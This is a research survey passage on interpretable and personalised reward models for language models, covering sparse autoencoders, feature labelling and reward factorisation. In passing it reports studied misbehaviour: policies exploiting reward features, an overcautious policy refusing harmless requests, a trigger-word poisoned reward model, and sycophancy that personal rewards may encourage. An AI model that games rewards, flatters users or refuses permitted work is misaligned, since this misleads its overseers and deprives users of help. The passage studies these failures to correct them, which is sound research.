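The gap in variance is much wider for language model responses. With 15 directions each, the named set captured only 14.4% as much variance as PCA. Most of the variance PCA captures in those embeddings therefore lies outside qualities such as conciseness, clarity and depth. Some of the gap may come from subject matter. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured variance between responses drawn at random from the whole collection, which differ in subject more than two answers to the same prompt usually do. They didn't test whether either set of directions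 predicts people's choices between these responses.

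## Can sparse autoencoders find features that people can read?

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Unlike principal components, these directions don't have to be at right angles. Researchers hope a direction used only occasionally will correspond to something recognisable, such as a refusal or a bulleted list.

### Splitting a reward into features

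A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder turns an embedding h into a list of feature activations z, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the embedding:

z = TopK( W_enc·(h − b) )

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M·d_M + b

TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each dᵢ is the direction for feature i, and b is a learned offset. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖². *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, describes an older version that uses a penalty on the size of the activations, instead of TopK, to push most of them to zero. Neither version's training objective measures whether people can understand the features.

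If the reward head is linear, r = w · h + c, replacing h with its reconstruction splits the reward:

r = z₁(w · d₁) + … + z_M(w · d_M) + constant + w · (h − ĥ)

Feature i contributes its activation times a fixed weight, w · dᵢ. The last term is the part of the reward that the features miss, and it can be large even when the reconstruction error is small. Suppose the embedding is (3, 1), the reward head's coefficients are (0.1, 2), and the autoencoder rebuilds the embedding as (3, 0.7). The squared error is 0.09, less than 1% of the embedding's squared length. But the reward falls from 2.3 to 1.7, so the features miss about a quarter of it.

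*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by adding a second term to the training loss, λ(w · h − w · ĥ)², which gives an extra penalty to errors that change the reward.

The split also works only if nothing nonlinear comes between the autoencoder and the reward head. A language model has dozens of layers, each with its own embedding. If the autoencoder is on an early layer, researchers have to remove a feature and run the rest of the network again to find its effect, and the combined effect of several features may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

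### Thirty-two features for a dataset

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to describe preference data rather than to build a reward model. Its method, WIMHF, starts with the difference between the embeddings of two responses, as the PCA method does. The embeddings come from a general-purpose OpenAI model. They leave out the prompt because including it didn't consistently improve predictions.

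Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each of seven datasets, with 32 features and an average of four active per pair of responses. Autoencoders for the internal layers of language models often have tens of thousands of features, but two answers to the same prompt differ in far fewer ways, and they found that adding more features mostly produced redundant ones. They also let activations be negative, so that the sign of a feature's activation shows which response has more of that feature.

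To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with high activations and describes what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times with different pairs. A smaller model then applies each description to 300 held-out pairs, marking which response fits it better. The method keeps the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's activations, and drops the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant after correcting for testing many features.

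This tests the label, but not very strictly. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, even though it would explain only 3% of the variation in the feature. Movva and colleagues report that most descriptions did much better than the minimum, but they recommend reading examples before relying on a description.

The last step estimates how each feature relates to people's choices, using logistic regression:

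P(judge prefers A) = σ( α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ )

Here zⱼ is the activation of feature j and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ stops a feature from getting credit just because it tends to appear in longer responses.

Together, the 32 features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that B won, so guessing gives 0.5. A black-box reward model fine-tuned on the same data reached 0.766, so the readable features achieved about two-thirds of its improvement over guessing. The share was 93% on LMArena, where members of the public vote between two chatbots' answers, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, so these results provide little evidence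 about whether the method can find a feature for accuracy.

In one dataset, Community Alignment, some judges wrote why they preferred one response over the other. A language model matched 60.4% of 5,000 explanations to at least one of the response pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. The 33.3% is high because many explanations are short or vague, so the 27-point difference is more informative than the 60.4%. Three outside machine learning researchers rated 47 of the most predictive features and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer.

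### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish between the preferences a dataset can measure and the preferences its judges express. A preference for a feature is measurable if the two responses in a pair differ in that feature often enough. It is expressed if the difference also predicts which response wins. A dataset can't show what judges think of a feature that never varies within a pair, as in the earlier example of instructions for making a poison.

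Two datasets show how much this depends on where the responses come from. Participants in both PRISM and Community Alignment were told to start conversations about values. The PRISM responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model answered at all. For Community Alignment, one model was prompted to give four answers with diverse values, so the responses differed in content, such as whether they mentioned the environment. Because the first two steps of WIMHF don't use the labels, a developer can check how the responses differ before paying anyone to judge them.

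The expressed preferences also vary between datasets. The figures below are changes in the predicted win rate when a response has the feature, after controlling for length.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
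| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena and HH-RLHF point in opposite directions on safety, so a developer who combines them is training on contradictory evidence.

These results are correlational, because the regression controls for length but not for everything else that differs between the responses. On LMArena, refusals of toxic requests are often paired with responses that comply, so the 31 points could reflect dislike of refusals, a liking for the toxic content, or both. Movva and colleagues found a separate 14-point penalty for avoiding sexual content that remained after they controlled for refusals, which suggests that dislike of refusals isn't the whole explanation.

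The sustainability result is even easier to misread. Three-quarters of the judges in Community Alignment described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that they rejected answers mentioning sustainability because it was irrelevant to the question. To measure the causal effect of mentioning sustainability, researchers would have to show people two versions of an answer that differ only in that feature.

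The features are useful for correcting data, because a reward model trained on the data can learn the correlation whether or not it is causal. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the highest activations on the refusal feature, where one response typically refused a toxic request and the other complied. They swapped the winner and loser in each pair and trained a small reward model on the result. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and accuracy elsewhere didn't change significantly. Guessing would score 25%, so the model trained on the original data had learned to prefer unsafe answers.

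### Putting the autoencoder inside the reward model

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) made the features part of the reward model, in a design called SARM. They first trained an autoencoder on embeddings from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using about a billion tokens (words or word fragments) of web text. They took only the embedding at the end of each sentence because they wanted features that describe the whole sentence.

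They then threw away the decoder and all the layers above the middle one, and put a linear reward head directly on the feature activations:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M·z_M

Finally, they trained this model on 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, updating the reward head and the layers below the encoder but keeping the encoder frozen. Because SARM never reconstructs the embedding, its reward has no reconstruction error and is exactly the sum of its features' contributions.

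Once the autoencoder was trained, GPT-4o read the texts that activated each feature most and wrote a description of the feature. One feature, "calculations and programming", has a weight of +0.00080, and another, "harmful actions and advice", has a weight of −0.00088. Some labels are less convincing. The examples for "ethical considerations" include a routine closing offer to answer more questions, and the same sentence about reusable code appears as an example of both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". GPT-4o also rated how consistent each feature was, but it used the same kind of top examples as for the descriptions, so the ratings are weaker evidence than WIMHF's test on held-out pairs.

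A single SARM score is also harder to read than WIMHF's four active features, because the larger SARM has 192 of its 65,536 features active for each response. Fewer may be enough, since reducing the active features from 144 to 48 in the smaller model lowered its RewardBench 2 score only from 62.5 to 62.0.

Changing one weight has a predictable effect. If a developer multiplies wᵢ by a constant a, the reward changes by

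(a − 1)·wᵢ·zᵢ

and a response that doesn't activate the feature keeps its old score. Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight. The rewards for good answers to safety questions rose clearly, while the overall distribution of rewards for everything else hardly moved. However, "everything else" combined bad answers to safety questions with all the answers to other questions. If the bad safety answers had also gained reward, the larger group could have hidden it. A rise in reward for good answers doesn't show that the model ranks them above bad ones more often, either.

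The larger SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, ahead of the conventional reward models in the comparison. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its trained encoder with a random one of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. The pretrained features therefore help, but a model can predict preferences fairly well without them.

### Do the features keep their meaning?

SARM freezes the encoder, so a given embedding always activates the same features, but training the lower layers can change which texts produce that embedding. Training can therefore raise the reward of a preferred response by changing a feature's weight, or by changing the lower layers so that the response activates a positively weighted feature more strongly. For example, if "calculations and programming" has a positive weight, the lower layers could start to activate it for confident answers on any subject, and nothing in the Bradley-Terry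 loss discourages this.

GPT-4o wrote SARM's labels after training, so they describe the final model even if retraining changed what the features mean. Training on web text made the features sparse and distinct in the original network, but they may not have stayed distinct in the retrained one. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the features before and after retraining.

Studies of other models suggest that drift varies widely. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) examined a network that matches images with text. After standard fine-tuning, the original autoencoder's reconstructions were worse than guessing the average embedding, and about 80% of its concepts disappeared. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original embeddings limited the damage. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), by contrast, fine-tuning a language model on mathematical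 reasoning mainly changed a small subset of features.

The closest evidence comes from *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which applied autoencoders trained on the original Llama 3.1 8B to reward models built from it. The autoencoders reconstructed embeddings well in the first ten layers but much worse above them. SARM's autoencoder is halfway up a 32-layer network, above the layers that were reconstructed well. *SteerRM* attributes the worse reconstruction to reward-model training, although embeddings also tend to be larger in higher layers, which increases the squared error even without retraining. SARM's features may also have drifted less, because it was trained for only about 470 updates at a low learning rate.

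*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses frozen autoencoders to measure how fine-tuning changes a network, since any change in their output must come from the network. Researchers could test SARM's features directly, with little compute, by running a set of texts through its lower layers before and after training and checking whether each feature still responds to the same ones.

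Another solution is to freeze the language model, so that reward training can't change what the autoencoder features represent. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) took existing autoencoders and chose 128 features that were active more often in preferred responses and 128 that were active more often in rejected ones. They measured how far each response's embedding extends along the directions of these 256 features, and trained a small neural network to turn the measurements into a score.

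SparseRM gives up the simple sum, though, because its reward head is nonlinear. A response also gets a measurement on every direction, even if the corresponding feature is inactive. And the choice of directions makes little difference to accuracy:

| Input to the reward head | Safety data | Red-teaming data | Truthfulness data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
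| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Whole embedding | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions score within three points of the selected ones, much as random heads did well in the tests of the PCA method. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the features mean anything. SparseRM may have an advantage in filtering training data for a policy. When Liu and colleagues used the reward models this way, the policies scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher with SparseRM than with the whole embedding.

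### Removing features from existing reward models

Researchers can also use an autoencoder to look for faults in a trained reward model. An early attempt, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. The model's reward for "France's capital is Paris" rose when the response also included "Thank you. No problem!" or admitted a mistake that nobody had made. The model gave lower rewards to responses with web addresses. A reader who searched the training data found web addresses only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the preferred one in 199. Removing the relevant features reduced these effects but usually left part of them unexplained.

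Sun and colleagues' SteerRM is designed to correct one such fault, a preference for attractive formatting. A language model wrote 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown (headings, lists and bold text) and one without. SteerRM finds the ten features that formatting raises most strongly and consistently, which are nearly always in the lowest layers. When the reward model scores a response, SteerRM sets these features to zero and passes the rebuilt embedding to the next layer.

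Researchers tested six reward models on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles. In the hard questions the incorrect answer has the better formatting, and in the easy ones the correct answer does.

| Questions | Average accuracy before | After SteerRM |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Same formatting | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The lower score on easy questions is partly a good sign, because the models had been getting some of them right for the wrong reason. But a model that ignored style would do about equally well on easy and hard questions, and the gap shrank only from 42 points to about 30. The remaining gap could come from formatting features outside the chosen ten or from other differences in style.

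Ten features chosen for one model can also make another less accurate. When Sun and colleagues applied the features from the Skywork model to the Tulu model, accuracy on hard questions rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but accuracy on easy ones fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and the overall average fell by 6.5 points. Both models represent formatting in similar ways, but Tulu seems to rely on those features for other judgements as well.

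### Unstable features

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looked for features behind a different fault, in which a small change in wording reverses a reward model's preference. The researchers made such changes in three ways. They had GPT-4o paraphrase the most influential words until the preference flipped. They added a warning to the good answer and a statement that the bad one was helpful and safe. They also inserted a trigger word into the prompt for a deliberately poisoned model.

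One study trained autoencoders on the reward models themselves, which avoids the mismatch that limits SteerRM to the lower layers. A classifier using the feature activations detected paraphrased harmlessness pairs in a Llama-based reward model with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for one using the raw embeddings. Part of this accuracy may come from detecting GPT-4o's writing style, since the unaltered examples were original responses.

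Correcting the preferences was harder. One method, steering, suppresses the features that the changes activate most. The other leaves the embedding unchanged and corrects the reward by adding a learned weighted sum of the normalised feature activations. The table shows how many flipped harmlessness preferences each method restored and the reward model's RewardBench 2 score afterwards.

| Reward model and change | Restored by steering | Restored by correction | RewardBench 2: original | After steering | After correction |
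|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, paraphrase | 29.5% | 20.5% | 87.0 | 81.4 | 87.1 |
| Llama, added phrases | 25.2% | 81.3% | 87.0 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| Qwen, paraphrase | 44.0% | 33.3% | 83.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 |
| Qwen, added phrases | 60.5% | 95.2% | 83.0 | 57.9 | 82.6 |
| Poisoned model, trigger word | 95.1% | 21.3% | 41.8 | 41.3 | 41.5 |

Steering works very well on the trigger word, which activates a small, concentrated set of features. It restored fewer than half of the paraphrased preferences for every model tested, probably because each paraphrase makes many small changes. On paraphrases, the correction also restored fewer than half in the Llama and Qwen rows above, but it restored 65.3% for Beaver, a safety-trained model, and between 52% and 82% on a second dataset, about truthfulness. Steering also severely damages the Qwen model's general ability. One likely reason is that it replaces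 every embedding with a reconstruction from autoencoders trained only on HH-RLHF, which contains little of the mathematics and factual material in RewardBench 2.

The learned correction is safer but harder to interpret. It can put a weight on every feature in the dictionary, and the researchers didn't need to name any of them. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) shows why naming them would be difficult. It examined two features that strongly separated its two classes of examples. One clearly responded to mathematical symbols. The other responded to words such as "think" and "must" but also to common function words, and the paper calls its label only suggestive.

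### Recovering the reward from a trained policy

Beigi and colleagues' IR³ recovers a reward when nobody has access to the original reward model. It collects responses from a language model before and after RLHF, then trains a new reward network to pick out the one "after" response in a group with four "before" responses. In tests with five known reward models, the recovered reward had a rank correlation with the real one of between 0.81 (for ArmoRM) and 0.89.

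An autoencoder then splits the recovered reward using the formula at the start of this section. To find features that the policy has learned to exploit, IR³ needs about 100 to 500 examples of responses that earned a high reward for a bad reason. It flags any feature whose contribution to the reward on these examples is positive and at least two standard deviations higher than usual. For a policy that wrote overlong answers, it flagged 22 features. GPT-4o's descriptions of them fell into four groups: wordiness, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

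Beigi and colleagues then retrained the policies with a penalty on the flagged features. An overcautious policy went from refusing 23.4% of harmless requests to refusing 8.2%, and its refusal rate for harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. The best alternative they tried still left it refusing 14.5% of harmless requests; the alternatives included a length penalty and a stronger KL penalty. But those methods didn't use the labelled examples of bad behaviour, so part of the advantage may come from the extra information. Because IR³ needs such examples, it also can't search for a kind of exploitation that nobody has noticed yet.

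## Can shared features serve people who want different things?

Most of the reward models described so far use one set of weights for everyone. In the earlier example, 51% of people prefer answer A and 49% prefer answer B. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their pooled choices gives A a lead of only 0.04, because σ(0.04) = 0.51. It would give the same lead if every individual were nearly indifferent and picked A 51% of the time, even though only the first population would benefit from personal rewards.

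Barreto and colleagues describe the difference as a game. Let p be the probability that a particular person prefers A. A system that has to choose an answer before it knows who is asking can please people with a probability of at most

max( E[p], 1 − E[p] )

A system that chooses afterwards can reach

E[ max(p, 1 − p) ]

which is never lower. If the population consists of two firm camps, the figures are 0.51 and 1. If everyone is nearly indifferent, both are 0.51. Showing each answer in proportion to its popularity doesn't help the divided population either. It pleases people about half of the time, and it spreads the disappointment over everyone instead of leaving it all with the minority.

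### Shared features, personal weights

In Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model, which combines shared features f with personal weights w_h, person h's reward is

r_h(x, y) = w_h · f(x, y)

The features come from a language model with 2 billion parameters whose last layer was replaced with d outputs. Training requires ordinary preference pairs, each with an anonymous label identifying the rater who judged it, but raters don't have to explain their choices. The network and all the raters' weights are trained together to maximize the probability of the recorded choices under the Bradley-Terry model.

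The designer then freezes the network and fits each newcomer's d weights by logistic regression. If d is too small, the features can't express how people differ, but if it is too large, training can in effect learn a separate reward for each rater, which doesn't help with newcomers.

### Few raters, many labels

Barreto and colleagues also worked out how far a model's loss on the training data can be from its loss on the whole population. Suppose m raters, drawn at random from that population, each judge n pairs. For a model fixed in advance and a loss scaled from 0 to 1, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

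(1/3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18·g·m·(V_within/n + V_between) ) ], with g = ln(2/δ)

V_within is how much the loss varies between pairs for the same person, averaged over people. V_between is how much the average loss varies from one person to another. Extra labels from the same raters shrink only the V_within term, so the error from having few raters remains.

In an invented example, V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. With 20 raters giving 100 labels each, the bound is 0.149. Unlimited labels from the same raters would lower it only to 0.148, but collecting the same total of 2,000 labels, one from each of 2,000 raters, would lower it to 0.014.

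A second version of the bound applies to the model that training selects. It adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models training could have selected. Personal weights increase that number, so they are a disadvantage if people all want the same thing.

The model needs several labels from each rater to learn which preferences go together. If each rater gave only one label, the divided population and the indifferent one would again produce identical data. A designer therefore shouldn't collect only one label per rater, even though that gives the lowest bound for a fixed number of labels.

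### How many answers a newcomer has to give

To test the model, Barreto and colleagues simulated people with known tastes. They defined 13 measurable properties of a response, including its length, its share of adverbs and its alliteration. Each simulated person liked or disliked each property, which gives 8,192 possible combinations of tastes. The model was not given the 13 properties. It learned 32 features of its own from 60 raters and then predicted the choices of 500 new raters.

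A single shared reward predicted 62.6% of those choices. The personal version reached 54.8% after one answer from the newcomer, 58.9% after five, 70.5% after ten and 79.0% after ninety. With five answers or fewer, personal weights were less accurate than the shared reward. Starting each newcomer with the average rater's weights and adjusting them gradually as answers accumulate would probably avoid this.

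The researchers also tested whether the rater labels are needed during training. They trained an ordinary shared reward model, then fitted personal weights to the outputs of its second-to-last layer. After ten answers, this predicted 62.9% of choices, hardly better than the shared reward. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned from pooled data miss what people disagree about. That would also be a concern for the PCA method, which adapts to five labelled pairs but takes its components from pooled ones. But the comparison with the reward-feature model isn't quite fair, since the ordinary model needed 1,024 personal weights fitted from ten answers and the reward-feature model needed only 32.

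Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when their prompts included ten of the newcomer's choices. Both models are old, and few real people choose answers based on the adverbs in them.

A more realistic test used eight or ten existing reward models in place of people, with each in turn treated as the newcomer. After 50 answers, the reward-feature model matched or beat the shared reward in most cases. The researchers kept only pairs on which at least three of the stand-in models disagreed with the majority, so the benefit on everyday prompts would be smaller.

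### LoRe, PReF and a method that tracks uncertainty

Two other teams developed almost the same design at about the same time. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the frozen embeddings of an existing reward model and learns a linear map from them to a few shared rewards. Each person's weights on these rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1. This makes the weights easy to fit, but if every shared reward ranks A above B, the model can't represent anyone who prefers B.

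*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called PReF, which allows any weights but penalizes large ones. Learning features and weights together is unstable because each depends on the other, so PReF starts from the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of people's judgments on response pairs. This requires many people to judge the same pairs, which most datasets don't provide, so most of the paper's experiments used language models to simulate users.

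PReF also chooses its questions. It looks for the pair whose feature difference x gives the largest value of

xᵀH⁻¹x

where H adds up the information p(1 − p)·xxᵀ from the answers so far, plus a term for the penalty. The result is large when x points in a direction that earlier answers have said little about. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

Both methods end with a single estimate of a person's weights, however little evidence there is. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each person by a bell curve with a centre and a spread. A network turns each answer into a bell curve, and the method combines these curves, giving narrower ones more influence. Each shared reward also has a curve, and a person's weight on that reward is larger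 when its curve is close to theirs. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Once the network has read the answers, finding the weights takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that run an optimisation for each newcomer.

The spread measures only part of the uncertainty. Under the formula for combining curves, it shrinks with every answer, whether or not the answers agree. Two curves centred at −1 and +1 give the same combined spread as two equally wide curves centred on the same point, even though contradictory answers should leave the method less certain than consistent ones.

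| Method | Personal weights | Answers from a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model | Any numbers | 10 to 90 in most tests |
| LoRe | Non-negative, adding up to 1 | 9 for simulated people, 50 for Reddit summaries, about 4 for PRISM |
| PReF | Any numbers, with a penalty on large ones | 10 to 20, chosen by the method |
| Variational factorisation | Positive, adding up to 1 | Varies; tested with as few as 1 |

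### Gains that depend on who runs the test

Bose and colleagues reported large improvements for newcomers. When Lee and colleagues reran LoRe on the same datasets, the improvements shrank on Reddit summaries and disappeared on the other two datasets. The table shows the percentage of newcomers' choices that each method predicted correctly. The simulated people are the most diverse of the three groups tested, and the real people are PRISM participants.

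| Reward | Simulated people, LoRe paper | Simulated people, 2026 rerun | PRISM, LoRe paper | PRISM, 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 86.4 | 90.5 | 61.0 | 60.2 |
| LoRe | 93.3 | 88.6 | 71.0 | 59.7 |
| Variational factorisation | | 95.1 | | 61.6 |

The rerun used a different and much smaller network, which may explain part of the change. But the shared reward scored about the same on PRISM in both papers, so it is hard to see why the network would affect only LoRe. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than competing methods. A ten-point gain from about four answers per person needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

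The simulated people are an easy case for LoRe and variational factorisation because their tastes are mixtures of ten reward models, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, as both methods assume. PReF doesn't make this assumption. In the rerun, it predicted 94.4% of choices by people in its training data but only 81.1% of newcomers' choices.

With real people the gains are smaller. On Reddit summaries, the LoRe paper reported an advantage for newcomers of 6.2 points when each training rater supplied 100 labels and 2.4 points when each supplied 150. In the rerun, the advantage was 2.0 and 0.6 points. On PRISM, variational factorisation improved on the shared reward by only 1.4 points, but its probabilities were better calibrated, which may be more useful. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.084 to 0.027.

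Shenfeld and colleagues ran the most direct test, with 28 volunteers. Each answered 15 questions, then chose 15 times between GPT-4o's normal answer and one adapted to their weights. They chose the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging, especially because the features came from simulated users. However, no volunteer saw answers adapted to someone else's weights, so some of the gain could come from changes that almost everyone likes.

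### Different features, identical predictions

Barreto and colleagues write that each learned feature can be interpreted as a criterion people use. Good predictions don't justify this. Take any invertible matrix A, replace the features f with Af, and replace each person's weights w with A⁻ᵀw. Then

(A⁻ᵀw) · (Af) = wᵀA⁻¹Af = w · f

In this example, Ana cares mostly about accuracy and Ben mostly about warmth. Each person's reward for each response is the same in every version, so no preference pair can show which version is right.

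| | Features: accuracy, warmth | Features: accuracy + warmth, accuracy − warmth |
|---|---|---|
| One answer's scores | 0.9, 0.4 | 1.3, 0.5 |
| Ana's weights | 2, 0.5 | 1.25, 0.75 |
| Ben's weights | 0.5, 2 | 1.25, −0.75 |
| Ana's reward | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ben's reward | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Ben likes both accuracy and warmth, and the negative weight in the last column means only that he cares more about warmth. An auditor who saw only that column would think Ben dislikes the feature and might look for responses that offend him.

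Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. Their penalty on large weights helps to settle the scale, but rotating a weight vector doesn't change its length, so the penalty doesn't determine the rotation. Still, when they asked GPT-4 to label the learned features, some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched traits they had given the simulated users. They assigned those traits at random, so the traits were roughly uncorrelated across users. That probably made them easier to separate than real tastes, which are often correlated.

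*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this ambiguity affects a reward whose true parts are known. One judge has several objectives and can say that two options are equal or that they can't be compared. In the researchers' model, a preference depends on the sum of the differences across objectives, and "can't be compared" depends on how spread out those differences are. Any change to the objectives that preserves both quantities is therefore undetectable from the judge's answers. With two objectives, the only such change is to swap them, but with three or more there are infinitely many rotations and reflections. These changes remain undetectable even after the researchers fix the scale of the conflict between objectives, which the comparisons also leave undetermined.

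They tested this with 5,000 comparisons from a simulated judge in a five-by-five grid. With two objectives, reaching a target in the bottom right corner and reaching the top row, the method recovered the reward for the target almost exactly and the right pattern for the top row. They then added a third objective, avoiding cells next to obstacles. This time the method assigned part of the obstacle penalty to the other two objectives, and it gave the "top row" objective a positive reward at the target, which is in the bottom row.

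The comparisons still determine the sum of the objectives, so a policy trained on the plain sum is unaffected. But changing one weight causes problems. For example, increasing the weight on "top row" would also make the target more attractive. Personal reward models with unrestricted weights have even more freedom, because A can be any invertible matrix, not just a rotation.

### What could fix the axes

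Non-negative weights rule out some versions, including the one that gives Ben a weight of −0.75. They don't rule out all of them. Suppose one person cares only about accuracy and another only about warmth, with weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The features could instead be

1.5·accuracy − 0.5·warmth and 1.5·warmth − 0.5·accuracy

with weights of (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). These weights are still non-negative and add up to 1, but each feature now penalises a quality that neither person dislikes. Excluding this version takes a further rule, such as requiring each feature to match the complete taste of some real rater.

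Sparsity is another possible rule. If Ana cared only about accuracy, her weights would be (2, 0) in the first version of the table and (1, 1) in the second. With the features on a common scale, a penalty that favours zeros would select the first. This works if most people care about only a few features, and if different people care about different ones. It doesn't help with someone who gives every feature a little weight. Some reward models apply sparsity to experts instead, activating only a few for each person or prompt.

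Named anchors are features that a designer defines in advance, such as word count or the score from a safety classifier. An anchor fixes what its feature measures, but it doesn't fix the weight. Suppose the reward is

w₁·length + w₂·f₂

where f₂ is learned. Training could just as well learn f₂ + length, and the weight on length would then become w₁ − w₂. A person with weights of 1 and 2 would appear to dislike long answers, even though the program measures length perfectly. The designer can prevent this by naming every feature, as Go and colleagues did, or by requiring the learned features to be uncorrelated with the named ones. The second option is partly a convention, because it credits the named feature with everything the two share.

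### Should every weight be personal?

A regression can learn someone's taste for flattery as well as their taste for brevity. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that personal rewards may encourage sycophancy, reinforce people's existing views and contribute to polarisation. The concern is realistic, because when Williams fitted weights to pooled human choices, avoiding sycophancy received a negative weight. With personal weights, the people who most enjoy being agreed with would get the most sycophantic rewards, and other people's choices would no longer dilute the effect.

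A shared reward isn't neutral either, since it favours whatever the majority likes. Barreto and colleagues argue that personal weights could let a model represent minority views that averaging removes. They suggest that the rules for collecting data should separate real differences of taste from denial of facts. They also regard the language model as a safeguard. In best-of-n sampling, the reward only chooses among answers the model has already written, so if they are all accurate, personal weights mainly affect style. This protection weakens as n grows, because the candidates are more likely to include a flattering or misleading answer. Reinforcement learning weakens it further by changing the model that writes the answers.

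A designer could instead make only some of the features adjustable:

r_h = v · s + w_h · t

Here s contains features such as accuracy and safety, whose weights v are the same for everyone, and t contains features such as length and tone, whose weights w_h differ from person to person. A newcomer's answers change only w_h. Someone who keeps choosing flattering falsehoods may end up with a warmer assistant, but the weight on accuracy doesn't change. The designer also has to limit the size of w_h, because the two parts are added together and a large enough weight on tone can outweigh accuracy.

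This arrangement depends on the features measuring what their names suggest. Suppose the shared part includes a weight of −0.5 on flattery, and the adjustable "warmth" feature rises by 0.2 for each unit of flattery. At a warmth weight of 0.5, each unit of flattery still lowers the reward by 0.4, but at a warmth weight of 3, it raises the reward by 0.1. The user has reversed the penalty without changing the weight on flattery. The rotation problem makes this kind of mixture likely whenever the features are learned during training.

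Somebody also has to decide which features users can adjust. Length is an easy case, but mentioning opposing views on a political question could count as either tone or substance. If users can adjust this feature, they can turn it off and hear only their own side. If it is fixed, people who object to how the developer presents the other side can't change it, and they may belong to the minorities that personal weights were supposed to help.

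## Do the components mean what their labels say?

Anyone who adjusts a reward model's weights relies on the labels. A developer who raises the weight of a component labeled "cites sources" expects answers with citations to get more reward. One check is whether the label fits cases that nobody used to write it. Another is whether the component scores answers with citations higher, rather than merely being active on questions about research. The most demanding check is to change the component and see whether decisions change as expected from the label.

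*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) ran checks of this kind on explanations that GPT-4 had written for single neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. It found that even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect. A label can also pass one check and fail another. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that sparse autoencoder features whose activations match a concept in the input often do little to steer the output towards it.

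### Experts learned from preference pairs

The objectives in ArmoRM, the mixture-of-experts model with 19 rated objectives, had names before training began. Other mixture-of-experts reward models learn their experts from preference pairs alone, so the labels have to come afterwards. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, put several linear reward heads on a frozen reward model's embedding. A small router reads the prompt x and gives each head, or expert, a weight πₖ(x). Training fits

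P(judge prefers A to B) = π₁(x)·σ(Δ₁) + … + π_K(x)·σ(Δ_K)

where Δₖ is the difference between expert k's scores for A and B.

This formula averages the experts' probabilities, so the experts can keep disagreeing. Suppose two experts have equal weights and give the winning answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. The gradient is 0.099 on the first expert's score difference but only 0.011 on the second's, so training barely corrects the second expert. If the formula averaged the scores before converting them to a probability, both gradients would be about 0.38.

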